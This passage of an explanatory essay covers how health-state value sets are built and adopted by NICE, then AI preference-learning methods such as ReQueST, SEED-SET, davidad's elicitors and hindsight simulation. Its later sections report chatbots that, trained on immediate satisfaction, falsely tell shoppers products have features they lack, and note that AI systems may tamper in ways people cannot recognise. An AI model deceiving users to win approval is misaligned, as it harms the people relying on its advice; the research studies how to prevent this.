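Fixed deductions could be wrong for some combinations of problems. Losing the ability to walk might matter less to someone who already can't do any of their usual activities, or it might matter more. A model that allowed for every such interaction between two dimensions would need 160 more numbers (ten pairs of dimensions, with sixteen combinations of levels each), too many to estimate from 102 states. Rowen and colleagues argue that existing data show no need for interactions between particular levels.

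That is weaker than a direct test. The plan for choosing between candidate models puts logical consistency first (worse health never scores higher), then statistical significance and two standard measures of fit, and last the average size of the errors. It also calls for comparing results from the 86 standard states with results from all 102, but not for setting some states aside and checking the model's predictions against what people say about them. The Indian study came closest, because it had answers for 150 states and could show which additions helped. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) mentions that critics have recently asked whether anyone has adequately justified and tested the step from the sampled states to all the rest.

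If more answers per state didn't help in India, random scatter in people's answers was probably not the main source of error, and the remaining error came from the shape of the model or the choice of states. This is encouraging in one respect, because researchers can look for both kinds of error by paying for interviews about more states. Few other value models have this advantage, since researchers can describe any of the 3,125 EQ-5D states to a new group of people.

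Regression cannot correct for aspects of health that the questionnaire leaves out. Two people who tick the same five boxes get the same score, even if one of them is also losing their hearing. *A new value set, an old question*, a 2026 conference abstract, reviewed NICE appraisals of medicines since January 2022 and found nine explicit arguments that the EQ-5D was the wrong measure. Seven were that it was insensitive or gave implausible results, and two were that it missed an aspect of health. Appraisers generally accepted the arguments about a missing aspect but were divided on insensitivity.

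### Two value sets for the same answers

England's first value set for the five-level form shows how much the method matters. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018) used one model to combine answers from 996 people, who each completed ten time trade-off tasks and seven discrete choices. Independent reviewers criticised the data because many answers were at the values that take the fewest steps to reach (1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1), some participants scored worse states above better ones, and some interviewers had not followed the protocol. The researchers defended their work, but NICE declined to use the value set.

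Cheng and colleagues scored the answers of 7,169 adults in a national health survey with both the England set and the new UK set. The averages were almost identical, at 0.885 and 0.891. But among the 159 people who called their own health very bad, the average was 0.313 with the England set and 0.243 with the UK set. Pain accounted for most of the gap at the severe end. The value of 55555 is also lower in the UK set, at −0.567 compared with −0.285 in the England set. About 84% of the people in the UK study lived in England, so the change of population can explain little of these differences. The rest comes from some mixture of task, model, interviewing and the years between the studies, and there is no outside standard for judging which set is closer to the truth.

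Wording also matters. Critics of the England study thought that people might not be able to tell "severe" from "extreme". Under their plan, the researchers on the new UK study would have merged the two levels if an extreme problem had scored better than a severe one. Merging them would have removed the inconsistency but not shown what participants took the words to mean.

People also answer differently when the question is about society. A value set comes from asking people about their own lives. OHE notes that when researchers ask how the health service should spend money on people near death, many prefer improving those people's lives to extending them.

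### What the new set changes at NICE

Replacing the rejected England set took years. NICE's *Expert advice on EQ-5D-5L* had warned that a set which misrepresented the public could lead to bad decisions about public money, and that making a new one would be slow and expensive. NICE's interim policy was to convert patients' five-level answers to the old three-level values. In December 2025, as part of changes linked to a trade deal with the United States, NICE (2025) announced a cost-effectiveness threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY and government support for a new value set. It consulted on the new set in April 2026 and adopted it on 27 August.

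The old and new sets have nearly the same range, but the scores within it differ considerably. Biz and colleagues calculate that the average score across all states rises from 0.137 in the old set to 0.322 in the new one. The new set raises most of the scores that appear in appraisals, and raises the low ones most, so the gap between bad and good states shrinks. Some changes in health that counted as improvements under the old set count as deteriorations under the new one.

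An invented example shows who gains from this. Suppose the new set raises the value of an untreated patient's state from 0.40 to 0.60, and the value of the state after successful treatment from 0.80 to 0.88. Medicine A gives the patient one more year in the untreated state. Medicine B doesn't extend life, but the patient spends one year in the treated state instead of the untreated one. Each medicine costs £10,000.

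| | QALYs gained, old set | Cost per QALY, old set | QALYs gained, new set | Cost per QALY, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: extends life | 0.40 | £25,000 | 0.60 | £16,700 |
| B: improves life | 0.40 | £25,000 | 0.28 | £35,700 |

The two medicines were equally good value before. Now A is well inside the threshold and B is just outside it, although neither has changed.

Biz and colleagues found this pattern when they reran 39 of NICE's past decisions with the new values. For the 17 cancer medicines, which mostly extend life, the cost per QALY fell by a median of 12%. For the 11 medicines that improved life without extending it, including treatments for migraine, psoriasis, ulcerative colitis and alopecia, it rose by a median of 59%. For the other 11, which also extended life but treated conditions other than cancer, it fell in seven cases. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026)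 accepts that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could be worse off, but argues that the new set measures benefits more accurately. Lamb (2026), writing for the drug industry's trade body in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that the trade body's own review of 71 appraisals also pointed to lost or restricted access to some medicines. Drug companies have a stake in that conclusion, but it agrees with the study that NICE commissioned.

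### Should the public or patients judge?

NICE requires values from a representative sample of the UK public. Schneider (2024) notes in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* that value sets are mostly based on the preferences of the general population and only occasionally on those of patients. Patients still describe their own health by ticking the boxes, but there is a dispute over who should judge how bad the described state is.

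In the survey that Cheng and colleagues used, only 44.6% of respondents reported no problems on any of the five dimensions. But just 1.2% were in a state that has a negative value in the new set, so almost everyone who gives such a state a negative value is imagining it.

People who live in a state of health often value it more highly than people who read a description of it, though the gap varies with the condition and the method, and some comparisons find none. One explanation is that patients adapt by finding new activities, learning to manage the symptoms and no longer comparing each day with the past. Another is that the five-line description lists problems but leaves out friends, work and books, so readers may picture a life filled with the problems. Readers may also picture the shock of falling ill and forget the years that follow. More generally, people can choose differently when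 they read about an outcome than when they experience it.

The argument for using patients' values is that patients know what the states are like. Someone who has had severe pain for ten years seems a better judge of it than a healthy person who has imagined it for thirty seconds. On this view, the public's values include a factual mistake, and a health service that relies on them spends money to relieve suffering that exists partly in the public's imagination.

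People who favour asking the public reply that the values are used to decide how to share money that everyone contributes among patients, and any of us might become one. A citizen who doesn't know which illness they will get can weigh migraine against cancer, whereas a patient with migraine knows only one of them. Using the same judges for every condition also puts the scores on one scale. If each group of patients valued its own state, scores might differ because the groups answer differently. Some of the most severely ill people can't take part, and in the UK study interviewers stopped if a participant became distressed or could not follow the task.

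Adaptation is hard to interpret because patients can give the same high score for different reasons. Some have found a new way to live well, and so have learned something the public doesn't know. Others have learned nothing of the kind, and have only stopped hoping for more or forgotten what full health felt like.

Using patients' values would not necessarily help patients, either. When patients rate their own condition higher than the public does, the measured benefit of a cure is smaller, because the condition is rated closer to full health. The measured benefit of staying alive with the condition is larger. The new UK set produced the same shift, which would again favour medicine A over medicine B. If a migraine charity successfully argued for using patients' values, it might become harder to get a new migraine drug approved.

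A compromise is to keep the public as judges but first let them hear from patients about daily life in each state. This would correct some of the public's mistakes in imagining those states while keeping one scale for all conditions. It would also make the description much longer than five lines, and somebody would have to decide whether the public hears from patients who adapted well or from those who did not.

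## Choosing which futures to ask about: the ReQueST algorithm

The EQ-5D form can describe only a fixed set of health states, so researchers could pick a well-spread subset before the first interview. Most futures can't be listed in advance like this. Somebody or something has to invent them, and the ones most worth asking about may be ones that nobody would think of. An early algorithm called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization) generates hypothetical behaviour for a rater to label, then uses the labels to decide what to generate next.

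Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, explain ReQueST's purpose with the trolley problem. A train is heading for some people, and its driver could divert it onto a second track, where it would hit others. One possible value model counts deaths. Another forbids the driver to kill anyone by diverting the train. The two agree whenever one of the tracks is empty or the train is already heading for the smaller group. A rater could label thousands of such cases without showing which model is right, just as no number of ordinary towns could separate V₁ from V₂. The models disagree only if the train is heading for the larger group and somebody is on the other track. That case rarely comes up by chance, so ReQueST tries to construct it.

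### The loop

ReQueST needs a generator, a model that can produce trajectories and assign each one a probability. To build it, the developer lets an agent act at random, records what happens, and fits a model of how episodes begin and how each action changes the situation. The probability of a whole trajectory τ is then

$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0)\prod_{t} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action taken there. The product on the right is a world model. Nobody has judged anything yet, and the developer can reuse the same generator for other tasks.

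The algorithm then searches for the trajectory that solves

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here J(τ) estimates how useful a label for the trajectory τ would be, and log p(τ) falls as τ becomes less probable. The number λ sets how heavily improbability counts against a query.

The rater labels each step of the trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe. A neural network learns to predict these labels, and the developer assigns each label a fixed number. In one test, a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. If the network gives a step a 50% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe, the step's score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the 10% risk of harm outweighs the 50% chance of success.

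ReQueST trains several such networks on the same labels (four in the simpler tests), starting each from different random values. The value model is this ensemble, which averages the networks' predictions. The algorithm generates new queries and refits the networks until the rater is satisfied with which behaviours the model scores highest and lowest. An agent then uses the world model to predict where different actions would lead and chooses those with the highest total score.

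### Four reasons to ask

Ideally, J would measure how much the rater's answer would improve the agent's later performance. Nobody can calculate this, because they would have to work out the best behaviour after every possible answer, in conditions the developer doesn't yet know. ReQueST uses four substitutes that are easier to calculate and generates a separate query for each. The examples come from a car-racing game.

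| Aim of the query | What the search looks for | Why it may help | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | Steps on which the networks disagree | The answer is likely to change the model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Highest predicted reward | Behaviour the model scores best | Some of it may be bad, and the rater can say so | The car drives down the road and takes a turn |
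| Lowest predicted reward | Behaviour the model scores worst | Real data contain few disasters | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Novelty | Behaviour far from anything already labelled | It spreads the queries out | The car stands still |

Uncertainty here means how much the networks disagree, which can be low even when their average prediction is evenly split. Suppose two of the four networks give a step a 100% chance of being good and the other two give it a 100% chance of being unsafe. The average is 50% for each label, and the disagreement is large. If all four networks give 50% for each label, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero, so this measure gives no reason to ask about that step.

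The disagreement is also zero when all four networks make the same wrong predictions, which can easily happen because they learned from the same labels. The second aim helps with this. Even if all four networks had learned V₁, a search for the highest predicted reward would show a rater the machine-run town, provided the generator could produce such a town.

### What λ trades off

This example shows what λ does. Let J be the gap between the scores V₁ and V₂ give a town, and suppose the generator assigns the log-probabilities below. The third candidate is impossible because its residents' say is −40 on a scale that starts at 0.

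| Candidate query | J | log p | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 0.3 | Total, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriving town | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.3 | **−1** |
| Machine-run town | 5 | −9 | 5 | **2.3** | −4 |
| Nonsense town | 45 | −200 | **45** | −15 | −155 |

With λ = 0 the search picks the nonsense town because the two functions disagree most about it, but a rater couldn't make sense of the question. With λ = 1 it picks the thriving town, which anyone could judge, but the functions agree about it. The search picks the useful question only when λ is between roughly 0.2 and 0.6.

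### Three tests

Reddy and colleagues tried ReQueST on three tasks. In each, a program replaced the human rater and labelled queries using the true rewards or, in the digit task, a large set of correctly labelled images. For comparison, they also trained value models only on real behaviour, from either an agent acting on its current value model or one acting at random.

| | Handwritten digits | Navigation | Car racing |
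|---|---|---|---|
| What the rater labels | An image of a digit | A move to a new position on a square map | A short drive, shown as images |
| Change between training and test | Training shows 5 to 9, the test shows 0 to 4 | The agent starts in the opposite corner | None |
| How the researchers built the generator | From images of all ten digits | By writing in the rule of motion | From recorded random driving |
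| λ that worked best | In between | 0 | As high as possible |

ReQueST did at least twice as well as the methods that used only real behaviour. The clearest result came from a navigation task, where the agent has to reach a goal near one corner and avoid a trap near the opposite one. In training the agent starts beside the goal and almost never comes near the trap, but in the test it starts beside the trap. The comparison methods recognised none of the unsafe positions, and their agents fell into the trap 75% of the time and never reached the goal. ReQueST's value model recognised every unsafe position, and its agent never entered one, in training or in the test.

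The same task illustrates the second aim. The value model began with a few demonstrations in which good positions were above and to the right of neutral ones, and it extrapolated that positions further up and right would be even better. The first queries for highest predicted reward therefore landed in the far corner, well past the goal. The simulated rater labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could act on it.

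How much each aim helped depended on the task. Leaving out the uncertainty queries hurt results in the digit and navigation tasks. In car racing, leaving out the lowest-reward queries hurt most, because they supplied the examples of driving off the road. Novelty queries helped at first in the digit task but later hurt, because they kept producing images that were far apart by the algorithm's measure but looked like the same few digits to a person.

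Realistic queries worked better in car racing and unrealistic ones worked better in navigation, but this is weaker evidence about realism than it seems. In navigation, an agent can move at most 0.01 of the map's width in a step, and each query consisted of one step from the starting corner, so a realistic query could never reach the trap. With λ = 0, the search could propose an impossible jump straight into it. Only the jump itself was unrealistic, and the simulated rater could easily label it because the rater looked only at where the jump ended. Reddy and colleagues designed the task as a sanity check in which λ = 0 should do better, and they tested only the two extreme values of λ.

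The car racing task is closer to what a human rater would face. The unconstrained search produced videos that made no sense, even with a high λ, so the researchers started every query from a real image and kept each later step within what the world model predicted. The test conditions in this task matched the training conditions, so strange queries were of little use.

Two other results suggest that much of the benefit came from the generator. In the digit and navigation tasks, asking about random samples from the same generator also trained the value model successfully, but more slowly. And when the researchers tested those value models under the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the methods that used real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. Hypothetical cases helped when the agent faced new situations that the generator could already produce.

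### Futures that no generator has seen

In both tasks where conditions changed between training and test, the generator already covered the unfamiliar region. Reddy and colleagues trained the digit generator on all ten digits, including the five missing from the training environment, and say this simplified the experiments. For navigation, they wrote the rule of motion themselves, and it is the same everywhere on the map. The car racing generator had to learn from limited experience, but that task had no unfamiliar region. So none of the three experiments shows what happens when the generator doesn't already cover the futures that the value model will have to score.

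The town example suggests an answer. Suppose the generator has seen only towns where contentment and having a say go together, and so gives the machine-run town the same log-probability as the nonsense town, −200. The nonsense town then scores 40 points higher than the machine-run town at every value of λ. As λ rises, the search switches from the nonsense town directly to the thriving one, so it never asks about the machine-run town, the one that matters. A generator that has never seen anything like a particular future can't tell whether it is strange but possible or impossible, and λ only controls how much strangeness of either kind to allow.

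The developer can respond by using a generator that covers a wider range of futures. A language model trained on centuries of writing covers far more possible societies than a recording of random driving does, though it has gaps too. The developer can also supply the rules directly, as Reddy and colleagues did for navigation, which works if the rules still hold in the new region. Laws of motion do, but it is much less clear that the patterns of present-day politics would hold in a town run by machines.

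Reddy and colleagues also note that people may be unable to judge behaviour in tasks with very long-term decisions, such as running a public transport system or planning a course of drug treatments. They suggest combining ReQueST with methods in which AI systems help people evaluate complicated behaviour.

### One human rater and a cliff edge

Three years later, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022), from researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, replaced the simulated rater with people. The agent has a first-person view of a small 3D world, where it has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version it can fall off the edge of the arena. In another, its reward depends on the distance between two blocks, which gives it an incentive to push the blocks and ignore the apples.

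Making the futures took far more human time than judging them. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the world, 160 hours in all, to provide about 10 million frames for the world model. One contractor then judged 500 short generated clips in eight hours. A second round took two hours and covered the 200 clips that the value model scored highest or lowest. For each clip, the contractor drew a curve with the mouse, between −1 and 1, to show how good each moment was.

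With the cliff edge, the agent trained with ReQueST ate two apples out of three on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST training had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes contractors made while exploring.

In one comparison, the researchers removed every recording in which a contractor fell or touched a block, retrained the world model and collected new judgments. The resulting agents were about as safe as before. The world model's training data no longer included any falls, but it could still show the agent walking towards the edge, and the rater marked that as bad. Human judgments can therefore teach an agent to avoid a disaster that the generator cannot produce, as long as the generator can show the approach to it and a person can recognise where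 it leads.

Some disasters happen without visible warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where one movement of the gripper could break the cup. A town might instead come to be run by machines through many small decisions to let a machine handle something dull, and a rater shown any one of them might see nothing wrong. Rahtz and colleagues also assume that people can recognise an unsafe state, but they warn that future AI systems may find ways of tampering that people can't recognise.

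The study shows little about how to learn what people value, because the researchers told the rater what to value. They asked for higher curves as the agent got closer to an apple, and negative ones near an edge or a block. These curves still captured the task imperfectly. An agent that maximised them would have walked up to an apple and stood there, so the researchers added a bonus by hand for apples that vanish when the agent is close to them. When they used the original labels of good, neutral and unsafe instead, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Even in a simple world with three apples, only about ten of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, which was too little coverage for the value model to learn much from.

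### Other ways to find the telling comparison

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) object that ReQueST keeps its rater waiting a long time while a computer works out each batch of queries. They have a person generate the queries instead, by playing a racing game inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, where the person can safely drive onto the grass or into other cars. The program cuts the recordings into clips, so the queries cover only what the player thinks of trying. The person then compares pairs of clips and gives a reason for each choice. In experiments with real users, this method took significantly less computing time than other ways of producing clips, and it could also improve the agent's driving.

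The reasons also affect how much a choice counts. If someone prefers one clip because the other is unsafe, the program can record the preference as certain, whereas it might record an ordinary preference as 75%. Under the pairwise formula, a 75% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1 points (the natural logarithm of 3), while a certain one pushes the two scores as far apart as the fitting allows. Safety reasons made the agents safer in the respects that users named, but the agents sometimes performed worse or became less safe in other ways.

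*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) changes the map on which people compare routes. In one task, a delivery robot has to learn how its user weighs journey time against different kinds of ground. The program samples several sets of weights that fit the user's answers so far, works out the best route under each, and asks the user to compare the two routes that should reveal the most. If the map has no gravel, no pair of routes can reveal what the user thinks about gravel, so the program also redesigns the map, for instance by turning grass into gravel. In tests, the method learned users' preferences more accurately and from fewer questions than earlier methods, and participants reported less mental effort. It still depends on a list of features that the designers wrote in advance, so it won't add gravel if gravel isn't on the list.

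Language models can also make the variants. In *PRIMT* (2025), a language model takes a trajectory that has won a comparison and edits as few steps as possible to produce one that should lose. Since everything else stays the same, the value model can attribute the loss to the edited steps. This could be useful for comparing descriptions of societies, because two complete descriptions differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell from a choice between them which differences mattered. *RENEW* (2026) instead uses human preferences to correct the world model itself. This addresses the weakness of generators, but only where people know what would really happen.

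### Test cases for stakeholders

*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies query selection to ethical testing. It aims to find the situations in which an autonomous system, such as a firefighting drone or a program that plans a power grid, most needs checking against the values of the people it affects. Each test is expensive, so the method can run only a few.

Their method uses two statistical models. The first predicts measurable outcomes from the design of a scenario. For the power grid, a scenario specifies which of 20 locations get local generating equipment and how much reactive power each can supply, 40 numbers in all, and the outcomes are fairness, cost, service to neglected areas and resilience. The second model uses a stakeholder's pairwise choices to learn how they would score any set of outcomes. The method then tests the scenarios expected to give the most information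 about the outcomes and the stakeholder's values, and to score highly under the values learned so far.

Splitting the model in two helps because a stakeholder's preferences are much easier to learn over four outcomes than directly over 40 design numbers. On the larger grid, a model without the split failed. SEED-SET produced up to twice as many of the best test cases as rival methods and covered the space of scenarios up to 1.25 times as well. When the researchers described one stakeholder who cared about neglected areas and another who cared about cost, the method produced different test cases for each.

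GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, played the stakeholders in these main experiments by following a written instruction. For the power grid, the instruction was to put neglected areas first, then cost, and to ignore everything else. The researchers measured success with a formula they wrote to match, the score for neglected areas minus half the cost. The experiments therefore show that the method can efficiently find scenarios that fit a known instruction, but not that it would discover what a real resident cares about, although the researchers also applied it to a dataset of people's real travel choices.

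Coverage has a narrower meaning here than it does for a value model that must score unfamiliar futures. Parashar and colleagues measure how widely the chosen scenarios spread across a space they fixed beforehand, and they assume that the list of relevant outcomes is complete. Each scenario in the firefighting test has 30 numbers, and only nine of them affect anything, but the measure as they describe it counts spread in all 30. A method could therefore score well by varying numbers that make no difference. The score also wouldn't show whether an outcome was missing from the list.

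### Davidad's elicitors

A plan by David Dalrymple, known as davidad, includes a search for such missing items. In the plan, AI systems help scientists build a detailed formal model of the world, and people write down requirements that any acceptable future must meet. A powerful system then searches for a strategy, and a computer checks a proof that the strategy meets the requirements with high probability. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad calls the AI services that help people state their requirements "elicitors". Some elicitors would look for trajectories that meet every requirement written so far but that people would strongly disapprove of. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that davidad proofread, describes these as extreme situations in which the requirements hold but people are still unhappy.

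In ReQueST's notation, J would be predicted human disapproval, and the search could be limited to futures that meet every requirement. If the requirements covered only survival, physical safety and living standards, the machine-run town would meet them all. An elicitor that found this town would show it to people, who could add a requirement about having a say, and the search would start again.

This is easier for people than writing a complete list, since they only have to recognise a bad future when they see it. Some of the elicitor's mistakes also do more harm than others. If it wrongly predicts that people will hate a future, a rater corrects it and loses a few minutes. But if it wrongly predicts that people will be content, nobody sees the future, and a shared blind spot ends up in the requirements. When the search stops finding objections, people can't tell whether the list is complete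 or the elicitor can't find what is missing.

Davidad replies to part of this that the list only has to rule out catastrophe for a limited time, not capture everything people value. A conservative rule can do that without a full theory of what is good, just as one can protect someone's hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels without understanding music. Kolly and Segerie think that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky, because the system would have a lot of influence throughout. They also doubt that people could easily agree on who the stakeholders are and how much weight each should have. The plan also needs a generator for the whole world, which they expect to be among the most ambitious scientific projects in history. Davidad thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

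The plan became a much narrower research programme. Dalrymple joined the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has put £59 million into *Safeguarded AI*, and in 2024 he marked his original post as largely outdated. The first *Safeguarded AI* thesis (Dalrymple, 2024) focuses on specific applications such as balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains. In it, the elicitors become features of a planned user interface that would help stakeholders state their goals, let people attack the results, and support new safety requirements when the old ones fall short.

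Dalrymple then cancelled the phase that would have paid a dedicated team to develop specialised AI for the plan, as he explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Dalrymple has since become an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped him run the programme, now directs it.

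Ammann's revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis, from May 2026, still includes the idea behind the elicitors. Ammann argues that as AI systems take over finding proofs, people's trust comes to depend on the requirements, so people need help auditing them. The new tools should reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, among other things. The initial focus is now cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. For a firewall, the equivalent of the machine-run town would be network traffic that meets every written rule and still lets an intruder in.

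## Showing simulated consequences before asking: reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation

Whether a chatbot's advice is good depends on what happens to the person who follows it, but in ordinary feedback, raters usually judge the advice as soon as the conversation ends. They have to guess the consequences, and much of what they know comes from the chatbot. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards a chatbot for making the future sound better than it will be. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates what happens after the conversation and shows the rater the result before asking for a verdict.

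*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later measured how strong the effect can be. The researchers put a chatbot in charge of an imaginary shop and looked at what it told customers about the cheapest product. Before training, it claimed that the product had the feature the customer wanted in 11.8% of cases where the product lacked it, and in 20.9% of cases where the chatbot had no information. After training on customers' immediate satisfaction, these figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%. The chatbot's answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested that it still knew the facts about as well as before but had become less committed to reporting them.

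A customer's thanks can mislead in the same way. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a small language model did customer-service tasks by day and was retrained each night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased the simulated customers. The customers could see the conversation but not the database, so they couldn't tell whether the model had done what they asked. A second model read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it picked for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the first model.

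### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues start with what the person eventually gets out of the advice. The conversation ends at time $k$, and the person then acts for $N$ more steps. Their utility is

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t^H; \theta^H)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t^H$ is what the person does, $\theta^H$ stands for their preferences, and $r$ is the reward at each step. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Let $EU(s_k, z_k^H; \theta^H)$ be the average utility to expect if the world is in state $s_k$ and the person is in state of mind $z_k^H$ when the conversation ends. The two values are then

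$$\text{foresight value} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim b_k^H(\cdot \mid z_k^H)}\big[EU(s_k, z_k^H; \theta^H)\big]$$

$$\text{hindsight value} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z_k^W)}\big[EU(s_k, z_k^H; \theta^H)\big]$$

The formulas differ only in where the state of the world comes from. The foresight value uses $b_k^H$, the person's beliefs after the conversation, which the chatbot has helped to form. The hindsight value uses $P^W$, a world model's probability distribution over states. The developer can keep the conversation out of the world model's input, so that nothing the chatbot said affects that distribution.

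The person's state of mind appears in both formulas because it determines what they do next. If the chatbot persuades someone to buy a particular television, the simulation shows what happens after that purchase. The advice affects the outcome the rater sees only by changing what the person does.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture, and none of the three on sale has it. Buying a suitable set at the best price would be worth 1, leaving with nothing is worth 0, and buying an unsuitable set is worth −1. One chatbot falsely says that a set has 8K, and the shopper is 90% convinced, so buying it has a foresight value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Another chatbot admits that no set qualifies, and the shopper leaves with nothing. A rater judging on the spot would prefer the chatbot that lied. If the rater first sees an accurate simulation of what happens next, the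 lie leads to −1 and the rater prefers the honest chatbot.

Liang and colleagues also prove that, as raters see more steps, their choices get arbitrarily close to those of a rater who sees the whole future. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, stopping after ten steps can distort the score difference between two options by up to 3.1 points, and stopping after fifty by up to about 0.05. The proof assumes that raters follow the pairwise formula. It covers only the length of the simulation, so it doesn't limit the error from simulating those steps inaccurately.

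### Why a mediocre simulator can still help

Suppose the simulator is right about the 8K question with probability $q$, whatever the chatbot said. On average, buying the unsuitable television then scores

$$q \times (-1) + (1-q) \times 1 = 1 - 2q$$

This is below 0, the score for leaving, whenever $q$ is more than a half. Even if the simulator is right only 60% of the time, the lie scores −0.2 on average, so honesty still scores higher. The simulator's mistakes make the feedback noisier, so training may need more of it.

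This works because the mistakes are scattered. If the simulator always predicted that one brand's TVs had 8K, whether or not they did, training would reward the chatbot for steering customers to that brand. Keeping the conversation out of the simulator prevents the chatbot from making a future sound better than it is, but training can still favor futures that the simulator overrates.

### The shop, the restaurant and the course

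Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise customers on online shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each scenario, the chatbot has a table of three options, each with a price and eight features, and some entries may be unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask about them.

Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, played the customer, the world model and the judge. The customer talks to the chatbot and then buys one option or leaves. The world model determines whether the purchase meets the customer's requirement. Given this result, the judge compares two such visits and picks the one with better service. The outcome is just a fact about a purchase, with much less detail than a written story or a virtual scene that a rater can enter. For each of the three tasks, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for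 validation, and used them to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

In one test scenario, no television had the required 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight told the customer that none did. The researchers scored true utility as in the example above, except that a suitable purchase earns the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438 gets 0.77.

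The researchers also replaced the large world model with the chatbot's own, much weaker model. These are the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, although at least 71% of them must have bought something unsuitable for average utility to be that low. Using the weaker simulator reduced utility only a little, which supports the argument about mediocre simulators. But it only had to predict whether a product had a feature, which is easy, and a simulator might do much worse at predicting the consequences of a new law.

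Hindsight training also improved results outside shopping, although both it and training on immediate feedback used only shopping conversations. On a set of tests for invented facts, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before either kind of training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight training.

A simulated outcome can leave out better alternatives. In one failure case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models definitely had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended the $950 model as the only one that met the requirement, and the customer bought it and found it suitable. During training, the judge had learned only how the chosen item turned out, so it could not notice that the chatbot had left out a cheaper one. Liang and colleagues also tried revealing everything about all the options, which solves this problem in a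 shop with three products. This would be much harder for a choice between futures, because nobody has a complete list of the alternatives.

### Two hundred shoppers

The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online in the United States. Each person got one of ten shopping scenarios, a requirement such as 8K resolution, and one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. They asked the chatbot about features or prices and received answers it had generated beforehand. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. After that, buyers learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could keep the item or return it.

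| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row shows why immediate ratings are a poor guide. People were almost equally happy with the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and the one trained with hindsight until they found out what they had bought. Their first ratings correlated significantly with true utility only for the chatbot trained with hindsight, because its customers had more accurate information when they rated it.

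The differences in the other three rows are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. But the study tested the chatbots that the method produced, not how people respond to simulated consequences. The participants learned the true entry in the researchers' table, and Llama-3.1-70B, rather than people, judged the simulated outcomes used in training. In a separate check, the model's choice between two shops agreed with the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested. This is reassuring, but it is also compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%.

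The researchers also told participants what to want and used a formula to determine how well they had done, so participants didn't have to work out their own values. The simulation only had to correct a factual mistake about an ordinary purchase. For the machine-run town, a simulation could correct an adviser who had called it a thriving democracy, but a rater who learned that the residents never vote would still have to decide how much that matters.

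Personal advice is somewhere in between. *Position* (2026), a paper urging AI companies to offer a mode designed for users' long-term well-being, notes that the answer people want to hear about a hard decision often differs from the one that serves them best. Hindsight is meant to solve this problem, but the outcome of a divorce or a change of career can't be looked up in a table. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple query to a world model may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

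### How much is lost when the outcome is imagined

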